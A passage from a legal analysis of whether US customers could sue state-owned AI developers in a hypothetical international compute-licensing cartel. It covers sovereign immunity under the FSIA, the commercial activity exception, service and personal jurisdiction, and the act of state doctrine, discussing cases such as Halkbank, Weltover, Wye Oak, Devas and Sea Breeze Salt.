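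The Second Circuit (2024) ruled against Halkbank. It treated the indictment as the executive branch's decision that the bank deserved no immunity. It deferred to that decision because it was consistent with the common law, which had never protected state-owned companies from prosecution over their commercial business. Halkbank argued that courts should defer only when the executive wants to grant immunity, but the judges cited a 1945 case in which the Supreme Court warned that recognising an immunity the government does not want can also embarrass the government. They did not decide what would happen if the executive's position contradicted the common law.

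The Ninth Circuit reached a similar result in the prosecution of the Pangang companies, four Chinese metals businesses accused of trying to steal DuPont's secret process for making titanium dioxide, a white pigment used in paint and paper. A grand jury first indicted them in 2012. In their first immunity appeal, in 2021, the companies relied on the FSIA, which the court assumed might apply. They offered no evidence of their own and pointed instead to the indictment, which described the parent as "state-owned" and "controlled by" SASAC, the Chinese government commission that supervises state companies.

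That was too vague after *Dole*. The Ninth Circuit noted that "state-owned" might mean only indirect ownership, and that control was irrelevant. Prosecutors had said earlier in the case that SASAC owned a steel group called Anshan, which owned the Pangang parent. The other three defendants were subsidiaries of the parent, so they would have failed even if the state owned the parent directly. The indictment called all four companies "foreign instrumentalities", but this didn't help them because the phrase came from the espionage statute, which also covers companies that a government merely controls or sponsors. Back in the trial court, the companies submitted evidence that the state owned the parent directly, but the prosecution's expert disagreed and they lost again.

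By the second appeal, in 2025, the Pangang companies' immunity depended on the common law because of *Halkbank*. Judge Collins considered separately which entities can have immunity and which of their actions it covers. He found that the older cases had given immunity to very few companies, but that it covered almost everything those few did. The FSIA instead makes immunity available to any company in which a state directly owns a majority, then removes it for most commercial conduct. In a criminal case, only a company with functions like those of a government department can qualify. The Pangang companies did not qualify because they made metal, and a theft that served a national economic plan did not give them governmental functions.

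Two of the older cases Collins discusses came from antitrust enforcement. In 1929 the French ambassador claimed immunity for a company that France had created to run its potash mines, and a federal court refused because the company was in a commercial business. In 1952 another court excused the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company from a grand jury subpoena in an investigation of the world petroleum trade. Britain had set up that company to secure fuel for its navy, which the court considered a fundamental government function. A state AI developer would surely cite the second case and point to its military contracts. The outcome would probably depend on how much of its work was for defence, and a cartel in commercial subscriptions looks much more like the potash case.

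The two appeals courts differ on how much the executive's view should count. The Second Circuit began by deferring to the executive. In the Ninth Circuit, Judge Collins considered the executive's view last, noting that thirteen years of prosecution made that view clear and only reinforced his conclusion. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Ninth Circuit Addresses Common Law Immunity from Criminal Prosecution* (2025) approves of both results but warns that letting the executive make the law of immunity, and bind the courts with its decisions, raises serious separation of powers concerns. It argues that courts should make the rule themselves but give weight to the State Department's knowledge of international custom. That seems the better approach, particularly when the government bringing the charges may also have trade disputes with the defendant's owner.

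The Supreme Court let the Second Circuit's Halkbank ruling stand in October 2025, and in March 2026 the Justice Department announced an agreement with the bank to defer the prosecution. According to Cyprus Mail's *Judge dismisses US criminal indictment of Turkey's Halkbank* (2026), the bank paid nothing and admitted no crime. It promised to avoid transactions that benefit Iran and accepted a compliance monitor. Banking Dive reports that the department cited Turkey's help in negotiating the Gaza cease-fire. According to Willkie's *U.S. authorities dismiss fraud, money laundering, and sanctions charges against Halkbank* (2026), prosecutors then asked the court to dismiss the charges with prejudice, meaning permanently. The judge did so on June 17.

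A state-owned AI developer could lose every argument about immunity and still avoid conviction in the same way, if its government had something the US government wanted. This would also make it harder for customers to win damages, because a criminal conviction for price fixing counts as *prima facie* evidence in their suits, but a deferred prosecution with no admission does not.

### The licensing body

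The plaintiffs might also want to sue the international body that issued the licences, for example if its staff had passed each developer's computing figures to the others. The International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945 gives such a body the "same immunity" from suit as a foreign government if the United States has joined it under a treaty or an act of Congress and the President has designated it by executive order.

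In 1945 foreign governments had nearly complete immunity, so international organisations did too. In *Jam v. International Finance Corp.* (2019), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the organisations still did. The corporation, the World Bank's arm for private lending, had helped to finance a coal-fired power plant in India, and local farmers and fishermen sued it in Washington over pollution. The Court held, by seven votes to one, that the 1945 Act follows the law on foreign governments as it changes, so international organisations now have the limited immunity of the FSIA, with the same exceptions. Justice Breyer dissented because he feared that lawsuits would interfere with the work of development banks. The farmers and fishermen still lost, because the lower courts found that their case was based on events in India, which put it outside the commercial activity exception.

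Granting licences and measuring computing power are regulatory acts that no private business performs, so a designated licensing body would probably keep its immunity for them. It would be more likely to lose immunity for commercial activity, such as running a paid exchange for unused capacity. The treaty that created the body could also grant it full immunity, like that of the United Nations. The President could limit or withdraw any immunity provided by the 1945 Act, and the Act would not apply if the United States never joined. After *Halkbank*, the law firm Sidley (2023) warned that international organisations, like foreign states, may be at risk of prosecution.

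### Who owns the real developers

Few of the best-known state-linked developers resemble Licensee A. The examples here reflect ownership as of 2025, but a court would need the share register from the day the complaint was filed.

China Telecom, a state telephone company, trains its own language models. Its shares trade on the stock market, but a parent group holds most of them, and SASAC is above the parent in the ownership chain. Pangang's immunity claim failed because of the same kind of ownership chain. Humain, Saudi Arabia's national AI company, belonged to the Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, at its launch. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, which makes the Falcon models, is the research arm of a government council.

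Governments hold smaller stakes in other developers. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, is a minority investor in Mistral. Investment companies owned by several Chinese cities have invested in Zhipu. In 2021 a Chinese state entity took 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary and a seat on its board. Investors call this a golden share because it carries far more power than its size suggests. DeepSeek, by contrast, began with money from its founder's hedge fund.

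| Ownership | Example | Instrumentality in a civil case? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct state majority | Licensee A | Yes |
| State holding company in between | China Telecom | Not through ownership |
| Sovereign wealth fund in between | Humain | Only if the fund counts as the state itself |
| Government research institute | Technology Innovation Institute | Probably, as an organ |
| Minority stake | Mistral, Zhipu | Not through ownership |
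| Golden share | ByteDance's subsidiary | Not through ownership |

Sovereign funds are the hardest to classify. If a fund is a separate company with commercial functions, the developers it owns are excluded under *Dole*. If its core functions are governmental, it may be part of the state, in which case its shares in those developers belong to the state itself. The Supreme Court described Halkbank's majority shareholder, Turkey's wealth fund, as part of the republic, but it did not have to rule on the point because the United States had not contested the bank's status. A fund that invests for profit in foreign shares and football clubs looks more commercial than one that manages the national reserves under a minister's orders.

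### Sorting Licensees A, B and C

A qualifies as an instrumentality if it was created under its home country's law and the state itself or a ministry still holds the 60% stake when the customers sue. A should prove that ownership with its share register rather than rely, as Pangang did, on its opponents' description of it. It would then be immune unless an exception applied. In a prosecution, the 60% stake would help A little, because the courts would look at what A does, which is sell AI services.

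B does not qualify through ownership, so unless it qualifies another way, the plaintiffs can sue it like any private company without needing an exception to immunity. B could claim to be an organ of the state, or argue that the holding company above it is itself part of the government. The second argument is stronger if the holding company has regulatory powers or carries out state policy, and weaker if it mostly collects dividends. B could also ask the court to disregard the holding company, but *Dole* allows that only in rare cases such as fraud, and B's own government chose the structure. Posner similarly held Motorola to its choice to operate through foreign subsidiaries.

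C has no state shareholder. Its government controls its output through the quota, but control does not make a company an instrumentality, and obeying a regulator does not make it an organ. C will have to rely on the order as a defence. Its government could still make it an instrumentality by directly buying a majority of its shares. Under *Dole*, the government could do this even after the cartel had ended, provided it did so before the customers filed their complaint.

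## Overcoming immunity through the commercial activity exception

As an instrumentality of its home state, Licensee A is immune from the customers' lawsuit unless one of the FSIA's exceptions applies. The commercial activity exception in 28 U.S.C. § 1605(a)(2) is the one that fits a price-fixing claim. To use it, the customers must show that their claim concerns commercial conduct by A and that this conduct has one of three links to the United States.

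### The three links to the United States

Under the U.S. Code, a foreign state loses its immunity when the plaintiff's action is "based upon" any one of the following:

1. a commercial activity that the state carries on in the United States;
2. an act that the state performs in the United States in connection with its commercial activity elsewhere;
3. an act outside the United States, in connection with the state's commercial activity elsewhere, that causes a "direct effect" in the United States.

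Because the Act counts an instrumentality as a foreign state, the customers can rely on A's own conduct and don't need to show that its government did anything. The first clause also covers any activity with "substantial contact" with the United States, even if much of it happens abroad. Selling subscriptions to American companies from a foreign data centre would probably qualify.

The second clause would cover a trip by A's sales director to Chicago to settle the American price list with D. Without such a trip, the customers might point to what D did in the United States to carry out the agreement. But the D.C. Circuit (2022) held that the second clause covers only acts of the foreign state itself. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae* (2025), filed later in the same case, agreed, though it allowed that a broader reading might include a third party acting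 on the state's behalf. Antitrust law often treats conspirators as one another's agents, so the customers could argue that D acted for A. That argument is ambitious, and the customers would do better to rely on the first and third clauses.

### What the action is "based upon"

Plaintiffs can nearly always find some detail that connects a foreign dispute to the United States, but the Supreme Court has twice held that such a detail did not defeat immunity.

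In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), a Saudi government hospital recruited Scott Nelson in the United States to monitor its equipment in Riyadh. He reported safety hazards there, and he alleged that Saudi police then arrested him, tortured him and held him for 39 days. Recruiting and employing an engineer are commercial acts, but the Court held that Nelson's claims were based upon the alleged abuse of police power, which only a government has. Nelson also claimed that the hospital should have warned him of the danger when it hired him. The Court thought this described the same injury differently, and that accepting it would let any plaintiff get around the Act by alleging a failure to warn.

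In *OBB Personenverkehr AG v. Sachs* (2015), the defendant was Austria's state railway, an obviously commercial business. Carol Sachs, a California resident, bought a rail pass online from a Massachusetts travel agent, then fell onto the tracks while boarding a train in Innsbruck and lost both legs. The Court held unanimously that the sale of the pass was not enough to bring her suit within the exception. Judges must look to the "gravamen" of the suit, the conduct that actually injured the plaintiff, which in this case took place in Austria.

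A could argue that it is in the same position as the railway in Sachs, because the offence under Section 1 is the agreement, the licensees made the agreement abroad, and the American sale only brought the customer into contact with it. The customers have a good answer. The rail pass did not harm Sachs, but the overpriced subscription did harm them. They should therefore be able to use the first clause for their purchases from A.

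The third clause may let them recover more, however. Most of the $600 million annual overcharge to US buyers may have come from sales by the other licensees, which are not A's commercial activity. Under the third clause, the relevant act is A's decision to join the agreement, and its effects include the higher prices that D charged. A would reply that D set its own prices, but D was doing what it had promised A, so its pricing was hardly independent.

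### *Weltover* and the nature of an act

The FSIA requires courts to judge whether conduct is commercial by its nature, not its purpose, but leaves "commercial" largely undefined. The leading interpretation is the Supreme Court's in *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover, Inc.* (1992).

Foreign lenders generally would not accept Argentina's currency, so Argentine businesses had to repay them in dollars. To help businesses keep borrowing, the government promised to supply the dollars at a set rate. By 1982 it did not have enough, so it gave creditors government bonds, called Bonods, instead. Creditors could choose to be paid in dollars in London, Frankfurt, Zurich or New York. When the bonds began to fall due in 1986, Argentina was short of dollars again and postponed payment without the creditors' consent. Two Panamanian companies and a Swiss bank, which together held $1.3 million of the bonds,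 demanded payment in New York and then sued there.

Argentina argued that the bonds were not ordinary borrowing because it had received no new money for them and had issued them to manage a national currency crisis. Justice Scalia, writing for a unanimous Court, answered that these facts concerned the bonds' purpose. The bonds were ordinary debt instruments that investors could trade, and private companies issue debt too. A government acts commercially when it participates in a market "in the manner of a private player" rather than regulating it as a sovereign.

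Scalia wrote that a government acts as a sovereign when it restricts the exchange of foreign currency, because no private company can impose such a rule. He considered a contract to buy boots or bullets for an army commercial, because private companies also buy goods by contract. A state-owned developer that sells model access to a defence ministry is therefore engaged in commerce, however important the ministry's work is.

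The Court then considered whether the postponement had a direct effect in the United States. Scalia's test for directness was whether the effect was an "immediate consequence" of what the defendant did. The effect need not be substantial or foreseeable, a point that the Seventh Circuit later relied on in the potash case, but it cannot be trivial. Although the creditors were foreign, the postponement met this test because money that Argentina should have paid into a New York bank had not arrived.

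A customer in Ecuador might therefore defeat A's immunity, at least if it signed up and paid in New York. But it would still have to show that the Sherman Act covers its injury under *Empagran*.

### *Wye Oak* and the dispute over direct effects

After *Weltover*, lower courts had to decide what counts as an immediate consequence. Wye Oak Technology, a Pennsylvania defence contractor, spent sixteen years litigating over this exception.

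In August 2004 Wye Oak agreed with Iraq's defence ministry to repair or scrap military equipment around the country. It submitted invoices for $24.7 million and asked for payment at the ministry's office in Baghdad. The ministry instead gave the money to a Lebanese businessman. That December Wye Oak's chief executive, Dale Stoffel, flew to Iraq to get the company paid. Three days after he met with the ministry and the businessman, attackers murdered him and a colleague. The company stopped work in January 2005 and sued in 2009.

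The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, allowed the suit under the second clause because Wye Oak had supported the contract from the United States, for example by writing software to track the equipment. After the case moved to Washington, a trial judge awarded the company $89 million. The D.C. Circuit reversed in 2022, holding that Wye Oak could not rely on its own acts, and sent the case back for a ruling on the third clause. The trial judge then found a direct effect because the company had wound down its American work after Iraq failed to pay.

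The D.C. Circuit's *Wye Oak Technology, Inc. v. Republic of Iraq* (2024) reversed again. Both the payment and the work were due in Iraq, and the contract did not require or necessarily contemplate any work in the United States. Wye Oak had chosen to do some of the work in the United States and later chose to stop, so the effects there did not flow immediately from Iraq's breach. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in November 2025, leaving Wye Oak with none of an award that had grown to $121 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rejects Challenge to Iraq Contract Immunity Ruling* (2025).

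Sources differ on how much the appeals courts disagree. Transnational Litigation Blog's *D.C. Circuit Limits Jurisdiction over Foreign States in Breach of Contract Claims* explains that the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits require the contract to name the United States as a place of performance, while four others are less strict. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that every circuit would have rejected Wye Oak's claim, since all of them agree that failing to pay a debt due abroad has no direct effect in the United States merely because an American company bears the loss. It acknowledged one relevant disagreement. The Second and Ninth Circuits require the American effect to be "legally significant", meaning that it matters to the elements of the claim, while the Fifth, Sixth, Tenth and D.C. Circuits do not.

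A would try to use *Wye Oak* by arguing that the overcharge was merely a loss that Americans felt in the United States. If its contracts say that customers pay into a bank in A's capital and that A performs the service at its data centre there, then on paper everything A does for the customer happens abroad.

This argument is stronger than it may look, but it should fail. Wye Oak was waiting for money in Baghdad, whereas the AI customers overpaid from the United States for a service that A delivered to them there, at a price the cartel had set partly for American buyers. The Department's brief explains that courts usually locate a tort (a civil wrong other than a breach of contract) where the first injury occurs, and an overcharged customer is injured when it pays. The overcharge would also meet the stricter test of the Second and Ninth Circuits, because it is the injury the customers are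 suing over.

The Department also saw no unfairness to American companies, because they can insist on payment in the United States or charge more for the risk of being paid abroad. Those are sensible options for a contractor, but they would not help the customers of a cartel whose members all used the same terms.

The closest recent case to the capacity cap is probably *Missouri v. People's Republic of China* (2024). The Eighth Circuit threw out most of Missouri's claims over COVID-19 but allowed the claim that China had hoarded masks and other protective equipment, leaving Americans short of them. The Department distinguished *Missouri* from *Wye Oak* on the ground that *Missouri* was about market manipulation. The customers would cite *Missouri* to show that withholding supply abroad can have a direct effect in the United States.

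Even so, the cap will be harder for them than the price floor. The D.C. Circuit has said that a direct effect "flows in a straight line without deviation or interruption". A floor on American prices meets that description. If A leaves processors idle in a data centre that serves only Asian customers, American prices rise only after those customers turn to other suppliers and worldwide supply tightens. The Seventh Circuit accepted such a chain in the potash case, but it was applying its looser reading of "direct" in the FTAIA. So A might be immune from a claim over the cap even in a court that would let the same claim go ahead against C or D.

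### Four acts by a state or its company

*Weltover* is easy to apply when the parties agree on what the government did. In a cartel case they will not, because an order to produce less and an agreement to sell less can have the same effect on buyers, and each side will choose the description that helps its case. The table sets out the competing descriptions of four possible acts.

| Act | The customers' description | The state's description |
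|---|---|---|
| A agrees on prices with its rivals | Sellers fixing a price | States managing a strategic technology |
| A ministry sets a national compute quota | An owner limiting its own sales | A regulator limiting an industry |
| A state votes on quotas in the licensing body | Producers dividing up output | Governments carrying out a treaty |
| A state tells its company what to charge | A shareholder directing its business | A government controlling prices |

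The first act is the easiest to classify, because private companies fix prices all the time and need no governmental power to do it. The best argument for A is that computing power within a country's borders resembles a natural resource, so deciding how much of it to sell abroad, and on what terms, is a matter of national policy. The trial court in the machinists' suit against OPEC accepted a similar argument about oil. But A promised its competitors that it would not sell subscriptions below a certain price, which is different from making law about computing power. Any reason of state behind that promise concerns its purpose, which does not determine whether an act is commercial.

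A national compute quota looks much more like the currency controls in Scalia's example. If the ministry limits every developer in the country and can punish those who exceed the limit, it is doing what no private company could do. The state can also point to the exception's wording, which refers to the commercial activity "of the foreign state". The Department of Justice reads those words as preventing suits against a government for regulating other people's business. Under that reading, the customers could not sue C's government over its quota.

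Plaintiffs have a stronger case if the quota applies to only one company and the government owns it. Any owner can tell its factory to make less, and a government should not gain immunity by issuing that instruction as law. The state's best reply is that the quota is still a binding legal limit, even if only one company is currently large enough to be affected. A court would probably want to know whether a private developer entering the market would have to obey the same rule, because a quota that binds any entrant is regulation.

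The state can argue that private companies have no seat in the licensing body and that its votes get their force from a treaty. The customers would answer that courts should look past the setting, because private producers also meet, vote on quotas and apply them. Competitors can run a common organisation without a treaty, as potash exporters do through Canpotex, their joint sales company. If the delegates were dividing sales among companies that their governments owned, the subject of the vote was commercial.

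The state should usually win in this situation. A vote to adopt rules that bind member countries is an exercise of public authority, even if the delegates were thinking about revenue. The link to the United States may also be weak, because each country must still implement the quota before a customer pays more. The customers would have a better claim if the licensing body had no power to set quotas and state-owned developers merely used its meetings to agree on them. In that case, the customers should base their claim on the agreement and use the vote only as evidence.

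Whether the fourth act is commercial depends heavily on how the government gives the instruction. Any parent company can tell its subsidiary what to charge, so a shareholder resolution setting A's prices would be commercial. A decree that makes it an offence to sell below a stated price is regulation. The government can fairly object that this distinction rewards states for using their coercive powers when speaking privately to the board would have been enough. That is an odd result of the nature test, but under *Weltover* the form of the act matters because passing a resolution and issuing a decree involve different powers.

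An instruction from the government matters mainly if the customers sue the government as well as A. They must then show that the government itself did something commercial, or that A was its alter ego. If they sue only A, they can rely on the agreement A made and the prices it charged, regardless of who instructed it. A may still have a defence based on its government's orders, but that defence is separate from immunity.

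The customers' complaint should therefore describe the price floor first, as a promise among sellers, and avoid attacking the licensing regime or any national limit on computing power. It should also plead the floor and the cap as separate restraints. Courts decide immunity claim by claim, so a judge could then dismiss the challenge to the cap without dismissing the rest. If that happened, the customers would need an economist to estimate how much of the 10% overcharge came from the floor alone. But after *Nelson* and *Sachs*, if a government quota alone raised prices, calling it a price agreement will not overcome immunity.

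### Serving the lawsuit under § 1608

Section 1608 of the FSIA prescribes how a plaintiff must serve lawsuit papers on a foreign state or its instrumentality, and a mistake in service can undo years of work.

For the state itself, the plaintiff must try up to four methods in order:

1. any special arrangement between the plaintiff and the state;
2. an international treaty on service, usually the Hague Service Convention;
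3. mail from the court clerk to the head of the state's foreign ministry, with a translation and a signed receipt;
4. delivery through diplomatic channels by the US State Department, if the mail has not worked within 30 days.

In *Republic of Sudan v. Harrison* (2019), victims of the bombing of the warship USS *Cole* lost a default judgment of about $314 million against Sudan. The court clerk had mailed the lawsuit papers, addressed to Sudan's foreign minister, to the country's embassy in Washington. The Supreme Court held that they should have gone to the minister's office in Sudan.

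The rules for serving an instrumentality are easier. If it has no special arrangement with the plaintiff, the plaintiff can deliver the papers to one of its officers or to an authorised agent in the United States, or serve them under a treaty. If those methods fail, the court can mail the papers or approve another method that is consistent with local law, provided the method is reasonably likely to give actual notice. Courts have generally been more forgiving of small errors in serving an instrumentality, especially if the company plainly knew about the lawsuit.

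The customers therefore need to know whether A is an instrumentality or part of the state itself, which depends on whether its core functions are commercial or governmental. A sells AI services, so it should count as an instrumentality, and the easier rules should apply. But if there is any doubt, the customers should serve A by both routes, because translation and postage cost very little compared with starting again. If they want to sue A's government, they must serve it separately.

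A then has 60 days to respond, while a private American company would usually have 21. If A ignores the lawsuit, the customers can win only by presenting evidence that satisfies the judge.

### Personal jurisdiction after *Devas* and *Fuld*

A court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the particular defendant. In an ordinary case, the defendant must have "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. A company usually has them if it has deliberately done business there and the lawsuit arises from that business. Under the FSIA, however, personal jurisdiction exists if an exception to immunity applies and the plaintiff has properly served the defendant. For years the Ninth Circuit required minimum contacts as well.

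The Supreme Court rejected that extra requirement in *CC/Devas (Mauritius) Ltd. v. Antrix Corp.* (2025). Antrix, the wholly state-owned commercial arm of India's space agency, agreed in 2005 to build two satellites and lease some of their radio spectrum to Devas, a private Indian company. It cancelled the deal in 2011, after the government decided to keep the spectrum, and arbitrators awarded Devas $562.5 million. Devas asked a federal court in Seattle to enforce the award, and the court entered a judgment of $1.3 billion, including interest, according to WilmerHale's *US Supreme Court Holds That FSIA Does Not Require Plaintiffs to Prove* (2025). The Ninth Circuit reversed because it found that Antrix had too few contacts with the United States.

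All nine justices disagreed with the Ninth Circuit. Justice Alito wrote that the FSIA requires no contacts beyond those built into its exceptions. But the Court did not decide whether the Constitution requires more. The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from depriving a "person" of property without due process of law, and Antrix argued that it was such a person.

Fifteen days later, the Supreme Court answered part of that question in *Fuld v. Palestine Liberation Organization* (2025), a case brought by American victims of terrorist attacks in Israel and the West Bank. Congress had given American courts jurisdiction over the Palestine Liberation Organization and the Palestinian Authority if they made certain payments or carried on certain activities. Both argued that they lacked minimum contacts. Chief Justice Roberts explained that the minimum contacts test comes from the Fourteenth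 Amendment, which limits the fifty states, and is partly designed to stop one state from intruding on another. That concern does not apply to the federal government, which has authority over foreign affairs, so the Fifth Amendment allows a "more flexible" inquiry.

The Court declined to say how flexible the jurisdictional standard is, or whether jurisdiction must also be reasonable. It found that jurisdiction under the terrorism law would be reasonable anyway, after weighing the interests of the United States, the burden on the defendants and the victims' interest in obtaining relief.

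The Ninth Circuit's *Devas Multimedia Private Ltd. v. Antrix Corp. Ltd* (2026) applied the same three factors when the satellite case came back. It assumed, without deciding, that Antrix was a "person" and that the Constitution requires reasonableness. The United States had an interest in honouring its treaty on arbitration awards, Antrix had ample resources and claimed no special hardship, and only an American court could give Devas access to Antrix's property in the United States. Jurisdiction was therefore reasonable. (Devas has not yet won, because Indian courts have since set the award aside and the trial judge must decide what follows from that.)

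This ruling affects state-owned companies more than other defendants. Foreign states usually cannot raise the constitutional argument, but Transnational Litigation Blog's *Forum Connections in Arbitration Enforcement* (2026) explains that most courts regard a separate state-owned company as a "person" with due process rights, so such a company could raise it.

A could try to distinguish both cases. *Fuld* concerned terrorism and a statute that named the defendants, and *Devas* concerned a treaty that India had signed. A price-fixing suit involves neither. But A sells subscriptions to Americans, and the customers are suing over those sales, which would probably satisfy even the old minimum contacts test that A wants the court to apply. The argument would be more useful to a state-owned licensee that sold nothing in the United States and joined the cartel only by holding back capacity at home.

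If Licensees B and C are not instrumentalities, the FSIA's rule on personal jurisdiction does not apply to them. The customers would rely instead on the Clayton Act, a 1914 antitrust statute that lets plaintiffs serve a company wherever they can find it. Steptoe's *Due Process Post-Fuld and Statute of Limitations for ICSID Cases* describes a defamation suit in which the D.C. Circuit still required minimum contacts after *Fuld*, because the court was borrowing local rules on jurisdiction. The Clayton Act is a federal statute, so the reasoning in *Fuld* should apply to it, though the Supreme Court has not said so. If a court did require minimum contacts, B and C's sales to American customers would help to establish them.

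Finally, the customers must choose the right federal district. They can sue an instrumentality wherever it does business or is licensed to do business, or where a substantial part of the relevant events occurred. They can always sue a foreign state itself in the District of Columbia, but courts disagree about whether that rule extends to instrumentalities. A might also ask the court to send the dispute to A's home country as a more convenient place for trial. The Ninth Circuit refused a similar request in *Devas*, mainly because of the arbitration treaty, so that part of the ruling would not help the customers much.

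### Can the customers sue Licensee A?

The buyers can probably use the commercial activity exception to overcome A's immunity, at least over the price floor. Their evidence should start with the agreement, A's American price list, and invoices for the subscriptions they bought. A will then struggle to explain why a promise about subscription prices was an act of government.

The exception is less certain to cover the capacity cap. In the example, neither the licences nor A's government required the cap, so A cannot plausibly call it regulation. A's better argument is that any effect on American prices was indirect. The customers would want figures showing that A held back capacity that would otherwise have served the United States, or that customers shut out elsewhere bid up American prices.

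If A's government had announced the same cap as a national quota before the four companies met, A would have a much stronger argument for immunity from claims based on the cap. Its promise to keep American prices above the floor would still be commercial.

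## Answering the act of state and political question defences

Even if the customers overcome A's immunity for the price floor, A can still argue that an American court should not judge a foreign government's acts. B, C and D can argue this too, because the act of state doctrine depends on whose act is in question, not on who the defendant is. For example, if the customers' claim required the court to rule that C's output quota was void, even D could ask the court to reject the claim on that ground.

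The act of state doctrine is a defence on the merits, as the D.C. Circuit repeated in 2025, so it does not limit a court's power to hear the case. The party relying on it must prove that it applies. Some judges still confuse it with immunity. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Suing Over the Price of Gas* criticises a 2024 Ninth Circuit opinion for treating the doctrine as a limit on jurisdiction, although the Supreme Court has said it is not one.

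### From *Underhill* to *Dunhill*

The act of state doctrine began with *Underhill v. Hernandez* (1897). Wielebinski (1982) recounts in *An Exercise in Judicial Restraint* that Hernandez, a revolutionary general in Venezuela, refused to let an American resident leave the country. The American later sued him for unlawful confinement and assault. By then the United States had recognised the revolutionaries as Venezuela's government. The Supreme Court ruled for the general because American courts should not judge what another government does within its own territory. In 1918 the Court applied the same rule to hides and lead that Mexican revolutionary forces had seized, so the original owners could not recover them by arguing that the seizures were unlawful.

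The US Supreme Court at first justified the act of state doctrine as courtesy between equal states. In *Banco Nacional de Cuba v. Sabbatino* (1964), it reasoned instead that the Constitution gives foreign policy to the President and Congress, and that judges could disrupt it by striking down foreign governments' acts one lawsuit at a time. The case was a dispute over the proceeds of sugar that Cuba had expropriated. The Court therefore accepted the expropriation as valid, despite the argument that it violated international law.

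Under *Sabbatino*, courts should also weigh several factors before applying the doctrine. The case for applying it is weaker if countries broadly agree on the relevant international law, if the issue matters little to foreign relations, or if the government responsible no longer exists. Congress disliked the result and passed the Second Hickenlooper Amendment, which lets courts hear claims to property taken in violation of international law but does not help customers who overpaid for a subscription.

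In *Alfred Dunhill of London v. Republic of Cuba* (1976), four Supreme Court justices, one short of a majority, would have excluded purely commercial acts from the act of state doctrine. If this exception existed, most state-owned companies that lost their immunity for commercial conduct would lose this defence too.

### *Kirkpatrick* and the Nigerian bribes

In 1981 the chairman of W. S. Kirkpatrick, an American company, wanted a contract to build and equip a medical centre at a Nigerian air force base. He agreed to pay a 20% commission to two Panamanian companies, and the money went to Nigerian officials as bribes. A losing bidder discovered this and told the Nigerian air force and the US embassy. After the company and its chairman pleaded guilty to American criminal charges, the bidder sued them for damages.

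To win, the bidder had to prove that Nigerian officials took bribes, which was also a crime in Nigeria. The trial court dismissed the case because such a finding would embarrass a foreign government. An appeals court reversed, relying on a letter from the State Department's legal adviser.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *W. S. Kirkpatrick & Co., Inc. v. Environmental Tectonics Corp., International* (1990) allowed the suit for a simpler reason. Justice Scalia wrote for a unanimous Court that in every case where it had applied the doctrine, a party needed a ruling that a foreign government's official act was invalid. General Hernandez, for example, would have been liable only if his orders had no legal force. The bidder needed no such ruling, because its claim depended on whether Kirkpatrick had paid bribes. The same facts might show that the contract was void under Nigerian law, but the American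 court did not have to decide that.

The US government had asked the Court to leave room for dismissing suits that touch "national nerves", a phrase from *Sabbatino*, but Scalia refused. Judges may use the *Sabbatino* factors to decline to apply the doctrine when it would otherwise apply, but not to extend it to cases in which no foreign act's validity is at issue.

Kirkpatrick had cited the antitrust case *American Banana*, in which Holmes remarked that nobody can complain in another country's courts about a seizure by a state. Scalia called the remark puzzling and unnecessary to the decision, and said it had not survived *Sisal Sales*. In that 1927 case, a group of companies had obtained Mexican legislation that helped them monopolise the trade in sisal, a fibre used for rope. According to a 2019 Department of Justice brief, the trial judge had dismissed the case because the scheme would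 have failed without the legislation. The Supreme Court did not dispute this but still let the government's antitrust claim proceed.

### Salt from Mexico

*Kirkpatrick* should have made the act of state doctrine a rare defence to price-fixing claims. But some appeals courts have continued to apply it broadly, often following a 1981 ruling in favour of the OPEC countries.

One of these cases involved Exportadora de Sal (ESSA), the world's largest producer of solar-evaporated sea salt. Mexico owned 51% of ESSA and the Japanese company Mitsubishi owned the rest. For decades, according to the complaint, ESSA sold only to Mitsubishi. A reforming director then signed contracts with other distributors, including the Mexican company Innofood in February 2014. ESSA dismissed him later that year and stopped filling Innofood's orders, which left Innofood's California customer, Sea Breeze Salt, with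 nothing to resell. Innofood and Sea Breeze sued for damages and an injunction, alleging that ESSA and Mitsubishi had agreed to shut out everyone else.

In *Sea Breeze Salt, Inc. v. Mitsubishi Corporation*, Judge Wardlaw (2018) held for the Ninth Circuit that the act of state doctrine barred the whole suit. She reasoned that a government can act through a company it owns and controls, so the question was whether the conduct of ESSA, the state-owned salt company, was a sovereign act. Mexico's constitution makes salt deposits the property of the nation, and earlier cases had treated a country's decisions about its natural resources as sovereign. ESSA produced 90% of Mexico's salt exports, so choosing a single buyer for nearly all of them was national policy, and a court could not grant any relief without judging whether that policy was lawful. The court had already found that the commercial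 activity exception removed ESSA's immunity, so a state-owned company can lose on immunity and still win the case.

The plaintiffs also asked the court to adopt the commercial exception from *Dunhill*. Wardlaw noted that the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had rejected it, the D.C. Circuit had arguably accepted it, and several others had not decided. She also left the question open, because the exception would not have applied to setting policy for Mexico's salt, which no private citizen could do.

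This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Kirkpatrick*. Wardlaw quoted the validity test, but then asked whether a court would have to judge the "lawfulness" of ESSA's decision. A decision can be fully effective in Mexico and still break American antitrust law. The opinion is strongest on the injunction, which would have governed how a state-owned company sold Mexican salt. Damages against Mitsubishi would have left ESSA's contracts in force. Wardlaw did stress that the holding was narrow and that it did not allow courts to dismiss every case involving a state-owned company.

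### Beer in Ontario

The Seventh Circuit took a middle course in *Mountain Crest SRL, LLC v. Anheuser-Busch InBev SA/NV* (2019). In 2000, Ontario's liquor board, a government agency, agreed with the operator of The Beer Store, a rival chain owned mainly by the big brewers, not to sell beer in packs larger than six. The agreement stayed secret until 2014. In 2015 the legislature approved it, and the province signed a new one with the same rule. Mountain Crest, a small American brewery that exported cheap lager to Ontario, sued Anheuser-Busch and Molson Coors.

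The court did not let Mountain Crest argue that the six-pack rule was itself price fixing and market division, because the rule was an agreement made by Ontario's government, and declaring an agreement illegal *per se* also invalidates it. But the court did let Mountain Crest argue that the two brewers had conspired to obtain the rule, and challenge their private conduct, such as The Beer Store's alleged practice of telling customers that Mountain Crest's lager was out of stock.

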